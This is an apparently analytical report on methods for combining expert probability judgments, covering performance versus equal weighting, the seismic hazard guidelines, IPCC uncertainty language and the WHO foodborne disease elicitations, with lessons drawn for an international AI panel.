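IDEA resembles the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In a traditional Delphi study, the experts don't talk to each other and the organisers aim for consensus. IDEA lets experts talk but doesn't ask them to agree, so that a dominant colleague or the wish to conform has less influence on the final numbers. To estimate a probability, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best estimate. Asking for the limits first discourages people from anchoring on their first guess.

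Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011. The questions were about geopolitics, such as whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, in groups of about ten. Some were intelligence analysts and others were self-taught in a subject.

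From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best performers into a "super-group" without telling them. This group forecast more accurately than the others in each year that had one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This test is closer to what Bolger and Rowe wanted, because the researchers chose the members on past results and then tested them on events that hadn't happened yet. The researchers also applied the classical model's weights inside the 2013–14 super-group, which improved its score slightly. They measured that gain on the same questions they had used to set the weights, and it wasn't significant either. Both results weakly favour using past performance. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, provides stronger support. It found that earlier accuracy predicted later accuracy, and its "superforecasters" were about 2% of its participants.

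Discussion also seems to help. Most participants' Brier scores improved after it, but Hanea and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without talking, so they can't rule out that the improvement came from a second look at the question. Participants who posted more comments and links were also more accurate, though keen forecasters may simply post more and forecast better. Discussion could reduce the benefit of averaging by making everyone's errors more alike, but the researchers found that the correlation between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after.

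Participants also became more confident after discussion, but among those who had answered at least 20 questions, the researchers found no clear relationship between confidence, shown by narrow ranges, and accuracy, measured by Brier scores. Without a test, then, analysts can't rely on status or confidence to decide whose judgments get more weight. An international body can still adopt the first three steps of IDEA at little extra cost and weight everyone equally at the end.

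### Montserrat

The longest use of the classical model in an emergency was on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting there in 1995. It buried the capital, Plymouth, and killed 19 people in June 1997. The authorities repeatedly had to decide which parts of the island people could live in and visit.

Volcanologists met regularly to estimate the probability that dangerous events, such as the collapse of the growing lava dome, would occur in the following months. Willy Aspinall, who led the elicitations, weighted their answers by how well each of them did on calibration questions, and officials used the resulting risk estimates when drawing the boundaries of the closed zones.

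According to Cooke, Aspinall departs from the standard method by preferring a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke says that this doesn't really fit the theory, since the guarantee that experts do best by answering honestly depends on the cut-off, but that it has worked well in practice. A low cut-off also helps on a small island, where the scientists have to keep working together and nobody wants to tell one of them that their judgment was given no weight.

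The Montserrat panels are much better evidence that performance weighting is workable than that it is more accurate than equal weighting. Colson and Cooke left them out of their comparisons because largely the same scientists served on one panel after another, so the results aren't independent. They left out the WHO's foodborne disease panels for the same reason.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on held-back questions in three of the six other hazard studies in their collection, compared with 23 of the 27 studies in other subjects. It scored 2.6 times as high as equal weighting in a study of the volcano on Tristan da Cunha, 1.5 times as high in one of earthquakes in Canterbury, New Zealand, and 1.2 times as high in one of tectonic hazards to nuclear waste in Japan. It did somewhat worse than equal weighting for Vesuvius and the nearby Campi Flegrei, for Icelandic eruptions and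 for melting ice sheets. Six studies are too few to show that performance weighting works less well for natural hazards, but a geologist could reasonably ask for a test on held-back questions before accepting the weights.

### Ice sheets and the upper tail

Sea-level planners care most about the upper tail, the small chance of a very large rise. Computer models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets are weakest there, because scientists don't know how quickly the ice could become unstable. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore used the classical model to combine the judgments of 20 experts in the 2018 study described earlier, published as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (2019). With 5°C of warming, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 178. With 2°C, the figures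 were 26 and 81. When the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of other glaciers were included, the 95th percentile for 5°C exceeded two metres.

An estimate like 178 centimetres depends heavily on which experts get the most weight, and in this study that changed with the choice of calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support performance weighting as a method but cannot validate any specific set of weights.

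In an earlier ice-sheet panel with 10 experts and 11 calibration questions, performance weighting narrowed the ranges. The informativeness score on the calibration questions was 0.52 with equal weights, 1.55 with global weights (implying ranges roughly a third as wide) and 1.04 with item weights (a little over half as wide). The calibration scores were 0.49 for equal weights, 0.40 for global weights and 0.62 for item weights, all acceptable and too close to separate the methods. Narrowing the range that much usually lowers the 95th percentile, so a coastal planner would prepare for a smaller rise. In the held-back test, which used global weights, the performance-weighted pool scored 12% lower than the equal-weighted one. Those results don't justify giving planners the narrower range alone.

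The IPCC used the 2018 elicitation without making its main estimate depend on it. For very high emissions, its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes assessed with at least medium confidence. It used Bamber and colleagues' results, along with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in a separate projection labelled "low confidence", which had a 95th percentile of 2.3 metres. In the summary for policymakers, the IPCC warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. A port authority could plan for a one-metre rise and check whether it could still adapt to two metres.

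## Should an assessment aim at the truth or at the range of informed opinion?

A port authority wants to know how high the sea will rise, and performance weighting serves that purpose by favouring experts who have judged known quantities well. For decades, engineers who assess earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants have instead tried to represent every conclusion that well-informed scientists could reasonably draw from the evidence, including conflicting ones.

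### Why American seismologists changed their method

In the 1980s two groups estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are so rare that the data leave much uncertain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, sent its experts written questionnaires and held no workshops. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, put its experts into teams, gave them all the same database and held workshops. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared the results at the 56 sites both groups had covered. For the severe shaking that matters most to reactor safety, expected once in 10,000 to a million years, Livermore's average hazard estimates were consistently higher. According to the NRC, one of Livermore's five experts on ground motion gave answers far outside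 the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the average.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidelines in 1997. Some sponsors wanted the committee to settle the dispute between the two studies, but it chose to recommend a better method for future studies. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, summarise the committee's work and conclude that hazard studies usually differ more because of how analysts ran them than because of the science.

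The committee told analysts to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that the informed scientific community would reach if all of it took part in the study. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the limits of what is credible. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that experts might agree on:

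- a single model or value
- a single probability distribution
- a combined distribution that represents the panel
- a combined distribution that represents the whole scientific community

They aim for agreement on the distribution of views in their field, which they think may be the easiest kind of agreement to get. Seismologists who can't agree on how quickly shaking fades with distance may still agree on how divided their field is about it.

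Aiming at the range of informed opinion changes how analysts treat an outlier. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Suppose the other four experts on the panel each put the probability at 1%. Equal weighting gives an average of 20.8%. If the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would share the outlier's view, the person running the study can give it a weight of 1/100, and the average falls to 2.0%.

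An outlying expert loses weight for being unusual, much as a pollster gives less weight to a group that is overrepresented in a sample, and nobody tests whether the expert is right. Budnitz and colleagues offer some protection, because they count an expert as an outlier only if that person can't support the view with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. But a lone expert who has noticed something real still has to persuade the others.

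### From informed opinion to defensible interpretations

In 2012 the NRC stopped referring to the "informed technical community" because some users thought the term called for an opinion poll. The committee had wanted them to do something harder and work out what scientists would conclude if they had seen all the project's data and gone through the same debates. The NRC now asks for the range of "technically defensible interpretations".

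The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) go further by telling analysts to drop an interpretation they consider indefensible, rather than keep it at a low weight to be inclusive. By that standard, the expert who was certain of catastrophic earthquakes would probably get a weight of zero instead of 1/100. The guidelines have moved some way from representing what scientists believe towards judging what the evidence supports.

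Participants have separate roles, so that people who argue for a model don't also decide how much it counts:

- **Resource experts** present data and its limitations, without drawing conclusions about the hazard.
- **Proponents** argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it, but take no part in weighting.
- **Evaluators** examine all the data and models, including any they developed themselves.
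- **Integrators** build the combined model and set its weights. They are usually the same people as the evaluators, at a later stage.

An evaluator may argue as a proponent for a while, as long as everyone present knows about the change of role. The NRC reports that some people who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models or even advised against using them.

The larger studies include at least three workshops, on the available data, on rival models and on the preliminary results. Experts who know what level of shaking a plant can withstand may come to favour a model that gives a convenient answer. The NRC therefore suggests that analysts show early results only as ratios to a base case, so that the experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing the absolute hazard estimates.

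The integrators record their judgments in a logic tree, a diagram that forks wherever more than one model or value is defensible. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. Analysts calculate the hazard for each path through the tree and multiply the weights along it, which produces a distribution of hazard estimates. The mean of this distribution is a linear pool that weights theories instead of people. A theory with ten supporters and a theory with two can get the same weight if the evidence for them is equally good.

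In the most elaborate studies, each expert builds a separate tree and a facilitator combines them, preferably with equal weights. Budnitz and colleagues think equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or equally dependent on one another. Since seismologists can hardly be independent, the facilitator tries to make sure they see the same data and hear the same arguments.

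Discussion can make experts' errors more alike, which is a drawback if the aim is accuracy, because similar errors don't cancel when averaged. With five experts, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.8 almost doubles the variance of their average. Discussion would have to cut each expert's own variance by nearly half to make up for it. It may well do so when experts start with different data or have misunderstood the question, but nobody can measure the effect without knowing the true hazard.

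### Reasons in place of test scores

The integrators decide the weights, rather than calculating them from scores on calibration questions. The NRC explains that classical elicitation treats experts as stores of knowledge, while participants in a SSHAC study become experts on the site as they study the data, challenge each other and build models. It therefore advises against calling the process "expert elicitation". Integrators must give a written technical reason for each weight they assign and each model they leave out. Independent reviewers follow the project from the start and check whether these reasons are adequate, but they aren't supposed to ask whether they would have chosen the same weights.

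The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range, and adds that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. That is true of the hazard itself, but calibration questions are about other quantities, whose values the analysts know. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that for any problem suited to expert judgment, there are measurements of related quantities. For example, researchers can't poison people to measure a chemical's toxicity, but they have results from other species.

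Cooke and Goossens classify the seismic guidelines as a "census" of expert views, and they consider agreement on how to represent a community the weakest form of consensus. The NRC has since reworded the guidelines, which are less open to this objection because they let analysts reject a popular but indefensible model. They still don't test the experts' calibration. However, the case for weighting experts by test scores isn't strong here, since performance weighting beat equal weighting in only three of the six natural hazard studies described earlier. A SSHAC team could still use calibration questions, without weighting by the scores, to check whether its members' ranges are too narrow. The NRC warns that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty and relies on training and debate to correct this, and a short test would show whether that worked.

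The guidelines' best-known application is a model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. A team of about 15 seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts developed it from 2008 to 2011 with eight independent reviewers, and it replaced the source models from both 1980s studies. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI paid for it together, so there were no longer two rival results to explain.

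This was a practical success, but it doesn't show that the method gives consistent answers. SSHAC's stricter criterion was that different groups applying the method independently should get results that agree within their uncertainty. The NRC likewise expects any suitable group of experts to reach the same outcome. Testing that would take two separate teams working on the same site, which few sponsors would want to pay for.

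### Balance and agreed wording at the IPCC

The IPCC also tries to represent a whole field without scoring individual experts. Its authors have no formula for combining their views. Like the members of the UN panel on AI, they discuss a text until they can accept it, but they also have a fixed vocabulary for expressing uncertainty.

Those who select the authors look for a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic expertise. *Participant Diversity* lists the other criteria: geographical representation, a mix of people with and without IPCC experience, and gender balance. At least one author, and normally two or more, should come from a developing country. None of the criteria concerns how well a candidate judges uncertain quantities.

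The balance has improved. In a 2024 interview with African Arguments, *We’re not quite there yet*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that it was aiming for equal numbers from developed and developing countries. Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* reports that the authors appointed in 2025 are split evenly between citizens of the global North and South, and that 46% are listed as female. But only 42% work at institutions in the global South, although this is a record. The UK has the most authors (59), followed by the US (55). The gap between 50% and 42% means that more citizens of southern countries work in the North than the other way round. Where authors work may matter more for knowledge of local conditions, and citizenship may matter more for making governments feel represented.

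Skea also pointed out that the IPCC can't direct the world's research. It can invite more authors from Africa, but they still have to assess a literature written mostly by scientists in rich countries. The mix of authors affects which questions a chapter covers and how they interpret the evidence, but it can't supply missing studies.

IPCC authors describe findings on two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%.

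Because each term covers a wide range of probabilities, authors who disagree can often accept the same one. Someone who puts a probability at 70% and someone who puts it at 95% can both accept "likely", although the first thinks the event is six times as likely not to happen as the second does. Confidence terms can also hide differences, since "medium confidence" may describe plentiful evidence that experts interpret differently or thin evidence that they interpret the same way. More research would probably help if the evidence is thin, but it might not settle a disagreement about interpretation.

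IPCC authors also use likelihood terms to adjust what models produce. For its 2013 report, the IPCC took the range covering the middle 90% of its climate models' projections of global temperature for the end of the century and called it only "likely", which allows up to a one in three chance that the true value lies outside. The authors did this because they judged that the models could share errors. The adjustment was sensible, but a reader can't see how many authors would have preferred a bigger or smaller one. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, draw on this treatment of the models to argue that expert judgment should play a central part in local projections too. The IPCC took a similar approach to sea level when it kept the ice-sheet elicitation out of its main "likely" range.

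Many readers misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words. An AI panel could print ranges next to its own terms with almost no extra effort.

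### The case against combining

Some elicitation specialists think analysts should often leave experts' answers separate. David Keith and Granger Morgan reached this view after asking climate scientists for probability distributions on how much the planet would eventually warm. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that averaging rival theories can produce an estimate no expert holds. He adds that the share of experts who support a theory isn't the probability that it is true. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, prefers to show each expert's distribution and check whether the differences would change the decision.

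Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% because they think present methods will stall, and five put it at 60% because they think progress will outrun control. The linear pool gives 30.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 11%. The median is also 30.5%, but adding one expert from either camp would move it to that camp's estimate. Nobody on the panel believes 30.5% or 11%, and a government that saw only one of these numbers would not learn that the experts disagree about whether progress will stall.

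However, a number that no expert holds can still be the right one to act on. If an official thinks the 1% camp and the 60% camp are equally likely to be right, that official's probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%. Keith's point about support is harder to answer, because the equal split came from who was on the panel. Inviting five more people from one camp would change the average without adding any evidence. A logic tree avoids that problem by weighting the two theories instead of the experts, though somebody still has to judge how plausible each theory is.

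A decision also needs a weighting, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 5% of the loss that the catastrophe would cause. An official who compares expected costs should buy it if the probability is above 5%. If w is the probability that the 60% camp is right, this means

0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w > 0.05

which is true when w is more than about 7%. An official who reads both estimates and decides not to buy the safeguard is therefore acting as if the more worried camp had less than a 7% chance of being right. By refusing to combine, the experts have passed the weighting to someone who probably knows less about AI than they do. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that the reason for consulting several experts is to get as much information as possible, and an expert's view of how plausible the rival theories are is part of that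 information.

Morgan's check still shows when the weighting matters. If the safeguard cost less than 1% of the loss, both camps would buy it, and if it cost more than 60%, neither would. For costs in between, a body could publish both estimates along with the value of w at which the decision changes. The official would then only have to decide whether the worried camp's chance of being right is above or below 7%, which is much easier than estimating the exact probability of catastrophe.

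### Which rule suits which aim

Cooke and Goossens link the choice of weights to the purpose of a study. A census gives experts weights according to how common their views are. For what they call political consensus, analysts usually put equal numbers from each interest group on a panel and weight everyone equally. "Rational consensus", as Cooke uses the term, calls for performance weighting, and he and Goossens advise analysts to choose one of the other aims if they can't find suitable calibration questions. The same reasoning extends to the other methods:

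| What the result should represent | Suitable rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate of the truth | Performance weighting if relevant calibration questions exist, otherwise an equal-weighted linear pool | Score it on questions held back from the weighting |
| The view of a typical expert | Median of a representative sample | Compare the sample with the expert community |
| The spread of views in a field | Linear pool with weights that correct for an unrepresentative panel | Run a larger survey |
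| The interpretations that the evidence can support | Logic tree with weights set by integrators | Have independent reviewers examine the reasons |
| Regions or interest groups in chosen shares | Equal numbers from each group, or regional weighting | Compare the weights with the agreed shares |
| A dispute between rival theories | Separate estimates, with the weight at which the decision changes | Ask each camp whether the account of its view is fair |

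An equal-weighted average or a median can appear in several rows, so a reader can't tell from the number alone what it represents. The 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers describes a typical respondent's answer. A ministry that puts it into a cost-benefit calculation treats it as an estimate of the truth, but nobody has shown that these researchers are accurate on such questions.

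## What happened when the WHO combined performance weights with regional panels?

The WHO estimates how much illness contaminated food causes in each region. To do this, it needs to know what share of cases of each disease people catch from food rather than from water, soil, animals or one another. Few countries have measured this, and a figure from Denmark may be wrong for Niger, where diets and water supplies are different. The WHO therefore needed estimates that were as accurate as possible and also drew on knowledge of every part of the world. In 2013–14, and again for estimates published in 2026, it recruited experts on each region and used Cooke's classical model to weight their answers.

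### The 2013–14 round

Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, report that the organisers asked members of the WHO's advisory group on foodborne disease, and of similar networks, to nominate experts, who then nominated others. The organisers considered education, jobs and years of experience, because choosing experts by their publications, as many elicitations do, would have excluded field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries. They approached 299 people, and 72 gave usable answers. The WHO paid none of them, and most of the dropouts who gave a reason said they lacked time.

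The experts covered 18 germs and parasites, plus lead, in 14 subregions, each a group of countries within one WHO region that had similar death rates. For nine of these hazards, the organisers formed a separate panel for each subregion, and experts chose the places they knew. For the other ten, they asked a single global panel for figures on all 14 subregions. Aspinall and colleagues count 134 panels, with 13 experts on average, but only 112 were distinct because many had the same members.

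A facilitator telephoned each expert and asked 10 to 12 calibration questions, to be answered without looking anything up. One question was what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent subregion had imported in 2010. The experts then had four weeks to answer the target questions, using any sources they liked. The material was available in English, French, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) reports the experts' estimates of how the foodborne share was divided among particular foods.

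Although only four of the 72 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the equal-weighted pools were acceptably calibrated because averaging widened the ranges. The wider ranges were less informative, with informativeness averaging 0.51 for the equal-weighted pools and 1.56 for individual experts. The performance-weighted pools averaged 1.14, so their ranges were about half as wide as those from equal weighting. Their calibration was often a little worse but still acceptable, and only the pool for lead scored below 0.05, at 0.045.

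Performance weighting had the better combined score in 69% of the 112 distinct panels, compared with 97% of the professional studies since 2006. (Hald and colleagues give 62% for what seems to be the same comparison.) Aspinall and colleagues attribute the gap to the compromises that a worldwide study required. The experts couldn't meet, there wasn't enough time or money for face-to-face interviews, and the facilitators were as new to the method as the experts. A shortage of good scorers may also explain the gap. The whole study had only four, so many panels probably had none.

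Both percentages overstate the benefit of performance weighting, because they come from the same questions used to set the weights. Aspinall and colleagues considered a test on held-back questions impractical, since it needs independent panels and a great deal of computing.

### The 2026 round

The 2026 round was about twice as large. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, report the final estimates, which are based on 1,463 assessments by 146 experts and cover 29 hazards in 17 subregions. The technical report, Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, gives larger numbers, 160 experts and 40 hazards, because the WHO didn't need every hazard the experts assessed for its final estimates.

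This time the WHO let anyone apply, though it excluded people working in industry. About 850 people applied, and reviewers judged 290 of them eligible. The organisers found another 152 through professional networks. The reviewers scored CVs, giving up to ten points each for degree, years of experience and, for academics, relevant publications. Government staff could earn points for seniority instead, so a food inspector who had never published wasn't at a disadvantage. Experts then rated their own knowledge of each hazard and subregion from 1 to 5 and assessed only those they rated 4 or 5.

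The WHO also put more effort into training. Experts could watch four short videos and answer practice questions that showed them how often their ranges missed the true value. Sixty-four trained facilitators were available for one-to-one interviews online. About 11% of the experts' calibration scores were above 0.05, up from 6% in 2013–14 but below the 26% in a review of other studies. The average score was 0.029, about nine times as high as before.

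Some of that improvement probably came from the training. Experts who did the practice questions averaged 0.042, compared with 0.015 for those who only watched the videos. But people who volunteer for practice questions may already be more careful, and the calibration questions had changed since the earlier round.

| | 2013–14 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 72 | 160 |
| Distinct panels | 112 | 505 |
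| Calibration scores above 0.05 | 6% | 11% |
| Informativeness, equal weighting | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Informativeness, performance weighting | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Panels where performance weighting scored at least as well overall | 69% | 69% |

The informativeness scores are comparable within a round but not between rounds. The 2026 figures for performance weighting use item weights with an optimised cut-off, while the 2013–14 figures use global weights.

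In 2026, Nane and colleagues tried five ways of weighting the experts in each panel and chose the one with the highest combined score on that panel's 13 calibration questions. Equal weighting came first or tied for first in 76 of the 505 panels. Using equal weights where they score better is a reasonable safeguard, but when five methods are compared on only 13 questions, the best one's lead will be partly due to luck.

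Performance weighting had an average combined score of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for equal weighting, a ratio of about 1.7. In the professional studies, the typical ratio more than halved on held-back questions. The two sets of ratios aren't strictly comparable, but a similar fall here would eliminate the advantage of performance weighting. Nane and colleagues report no test on held-back questions, but the WHO has published the experts' anonymous answers, so other researchers could run one.

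Equal weighting again gave slightly better calibration. About 8% of the equal-weighted pools had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with 14% of the performance-weighted ones. Perfect calibration would give about 5%.

### Filling the gaps between regions

The WHO wanted at least four experts on each hazard in each subregion, but achieved this for only 213 of 632 combinations. For *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, 22 experts assessed the subregion that covers most of the European Union, and 18 assessed the one that includes the United States and Canada. Only one assessed the subregion made up of Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. Typhoid typically spreads where water and hygiene are poor. Seven experts assessed it for the North American subregion, but none assessed it for the Afghan subregion or the one that includes Cambodia, Papua New Guinea and the Philippines.

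Analysts filled the gaps with experts on other places. For 56% of the combinations, they merged panels within the same WHO region, usually from neighbouring subregions. For 64 combinations, the whole region had fewer than four experts on the hazard, so they added experts on countries elsewhere with similar incomes. Twice they had to use everyone in the world who had assessed the hazard. Because merged subregions shared a panel, they got identical estimates, and there were only 505 distinct panels.

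Analysts usually merged a poorer subregion with a richer one, because richer subregions generally had more experts. They made an exception when the richer panel was so large that it would have dominated the others, and this was the closest the WHO came to regional weighting. For example, if the richest subregion had 22 experts, the middle one three and the poorest two, analysts merged only the two smaller panels.

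Nane and colleagues mark every estimate that relied on borrowed experts, so a health official in Yemen can see that most of the panel behind the country's *Campylobacter* figure had assessed other countries. Marking the estimate is more honest than leaving the cell blank or presenting the figure as local knowledge, but it doesn't make the figure more accurate. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing may hide real differences between places, and that fewer experts took part from some low- and middle-income countries.

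### Small panels and performance weights

Even after the merging, 150 of the 505 panels had only four experts, and 449 had fewer than ten. Small panels reduce the calibration of performance weighting more than that of equal weighting. In panels of four, the average calibration score was 0.39 with equal weights and 0.27 with performance weights. On average, equal weighting was better calibrated in panels of up to seven experts, and performance weighting was better calibrated at most larger sizes.

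Small panels are less likely to include anyone with a good score, so dividing experts into regional panels leaves performance weighting with fewer good scorers to favor in each panel. If 11% of experts score above 0.05 and they are spread evenly, a panel of four has a 63% chance of containing none of them (0.89⁴). For a panel of 13, the average size in 2013–14, the chance is 22%.

Performance weighting also helped least in several of the poorest subregions. On average, its combined score was 90% higher than that of equal weighting in the subregion that includes the United States, and 70% higher in the one that covers most of the European Union. It was only 26% higher in the poorest African subregion, 6% higher in the Afghan group and 5% higher in the subregion that includes Bangladesh and Nepal. In all three, the performance-weighted pools were clearly worse calibrated than the equal-weighted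 ones. The Western Pacific was an exception, with gains of 160% or more even in its poorest subregion, and Nane and colleagues can't yet explain why.

Even if a panel's members represent a region, its combined answer may come from only one of them. In 109 panels, two or more weighting methods tied for the best score. Nane and colleagues explain that this can happen when both optimised methods give all the weight to the same expert, but they don't say how many of the ties arose that way.

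Concentrated weights also make regional differences harder to interpret. Pires and colleagues found more regional variation than in 2013–14 and suggest that the new experts used more local knowledge. They may be right, since the 2013–14 global panel on *Echinococcus granulosus*, a tapeworm, put food's share of infections at 20% or 21% in all 14 subregions, which looks more like one general judgment than 14 local ones. But if a single expert dominates each of two regional panels, their estimates can differ simply because the two experts disagree. In the 2026 estimates, food's share of paratyphoid ranges from 1% to 77% across subregions. Some of that range surely reflects real differences in sanitation and diet, but nobody can tell how much.

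### Were the experts from the regions they assessed?

The WHO recruited people who knew a region, whether or not they came from it. Hald and colleagues map the 2013–14 experts by where they had worked for more than three years. In 2026, the experts chose their own regions, and the technical report lists their names but not their countries.

Many of the experts must have assessed regions where they didn't live. Pires and colleagues report that 83 of the 146 experts assessed the Americas and 43 assessed South-East Asia, the region with the fewest. The other four regions had at least 43 experts each, so there were at least 298 pairings of an expert with a region. Since each expert lives in only one region, at most 146 of those pairings could be with the expert's own region, and at least half were with a different one.

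This may not matter much for accuracy. A microbiologist who spent ten years at a clinic in Malawi may know more about infections there than a Malawian who studies shellfish in Norway. In 2013–14, Hald and colleagues checked whether one disagreement, over food's share of hepatitis A, was related to where the experts lived, and found that it was not. Half the experts put the share near the level in existing national studies, and the other half put it much higher. The pooled median for the richest subregions was 42%, compared with 6% to 12% in studies of Australia, Greece, the Netherlands and the United States. The pooled range was wide enough to include those figures.

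A self-rating of 4 or 5 is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. However, some experts showed caution by dropping hazards they had first chosen once they understood the questions better.

The WHO also tried to make it easier to take part in other languages by looking for facilitators who could conduct interviews in French, Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, Portuguese or Russian. Only about 15 interviews took place in a language other than English, and in three more the expert brought a colleague to help with translation. People who needed another language may never have applied.

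### Did the questions suit some experts better?

In 2013–14, the calibration questions distinguished only between developed and developing regions. For 2026, the analysts wrote 41 questions and gave experts 13 for each hazard and subregion. Some, such as those about access to clean water, were the same everywhere, while others varied by region.

The regional questions didn't always match the region. Analysts can only ask about things that someone has measured, and the countries that measure foodborne disease well are mostly rich. The disease surveillance questions for the Americas all used United States data, so experts on Haiti estimated American infection rates. Experts on Uzbekistan answered questions about the European Union. China belongs to the WHO's Western Pacific region, whose experts on gut infections answered questions about New Zealand and the Australian state of Queensland. A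 question about outbreaks in China went to experts on South-East Asia.

Testing experts on questions about other countries does less harm than one might expect. An expert on Haiti who doesn't know American infection rates can give a wide range, which lowers informativeness somewhat but has little effect on calibration, and calibration dominates the weights. The harm comes when experts don't realise how little they know about another country. The average scores show no sign that the questions favoured people who assessed rich regions. Scores for the richest European and American subregions averaged 0.012 and 0.014, compared with 0.038 for the subregion that includes Bangladesh and 0.044 for the poorest in the Western Pacific. The lowest average, 0.002, was for the African subregion that includes Kenya and Nigeria. Nane and colleagues don't break the scores down by nationality, language or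 profession, so the questions may still have disadvantaged some of these groups.

Profession might matter more than region. In 2013–14, the organisers made a point of including field workers but tested them partly on international statistics about food supply and child mortality. This gave people who compile such statistics an advantage over market inspectors, even inspectors who knew more about how people in their area get ill. Some of the 2026 questions were also far from the target questions. The published list includes one about the price of a laboratory test for dioxins in the Netherlands, which an expert could know without knowing how people in Indonesia are exposed to dioxins.

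### When reviewers overruled the experts

The final estimates depended on more than the performance scores. Three WHO task forces, on gut infections, parasites and chemicals, reviewed the pooled results and asked experts with unusual answers to explain or revise them. On the task forces' advice, the WHO decided whether to exclude judgments by people who seemed to know too little about the subject. Member states then reviewed the final figures.

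The task forces had to decide which of the experts' explanations to accept. They had assumed that people catch the bacteria that cause cattle tuberculosis only from food, but the task force accepted some experts' reasons for disagreeing. Experts made the same kind of argument about *Listeria*, and the task force rejected it. No formula can settle such cases, but Nane and colleagues published the experts' reasons and flagged in their tables the answers that conflicted with the task forces' assumptions, so readers can see what was in dispute.

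For two parasites, the reviewers discarded the experts' estimates of how people become infected. The estimates for *Toxoplasma* contradicted the parasite's life cycle, so the WHO used figures from the 2013–14 round instead. The estimates for *Echinococcus multilocularis*, a tapeworm, contradicted the available data, and results from a systematic review replaced them.

The calibration scores did not reveal either problem. The average score for the *Toxoplasma* panels was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.20 with performance weights, and the *Echinococcus multilocularis* panels also scored well above 0.05. The parasite experts had answered questions about food supply, child health, sanitation and disease reports. Their answers may show whether their ranges are wide enough, but not whether they understand how a particular parasite spreads.

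The scores were more useful for *Sarcocystis*, a parasite covered by only six expert assessments. The experts did so badly on the calibration questions that no weighting could produce an acceptable pool, and Nane and colleagues say the WHO should be told the results are unreliable. Bad scores were therefore a good reason to doubt estimates, although good scores were not enough to justify trusting them. Reviewers could catch the *Toxoplasma* error because biologists know the parasite's life cycle. Anyone reviewing estimates of the chance that AI systems escape human control would have far less established knowledge to check them against.

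### A separate question for each region

The WHO did not have to weight Africa's experts against Europe's, because each subregion had its own target questions. It brought in regional knowledge through recruitment and the choice of panels, and used scores to set weights only within each panel. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to individual countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda) in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*.

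The UN panel on AI could copy this design for questions whose answers differ by region, such as how AI will affect office jobs in Kenya or which kinds of fraud it will make easier in East Africa. The panel would need plenty of experts, or the WHO's rules for borrowing them, and a much faster process. The WHO's process took from December 2023 to October 2025, and the experts were estimating how people became infected in 2019. That delay was acceptable because infection routes change slowly, but an AI estimate that took as long would be out of date before it appeared.

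The design doesn't work for questions with one answer for the whole world, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2035. Experts from every region would be answering the same question, so giving more weight to one region would mean giving less to another.

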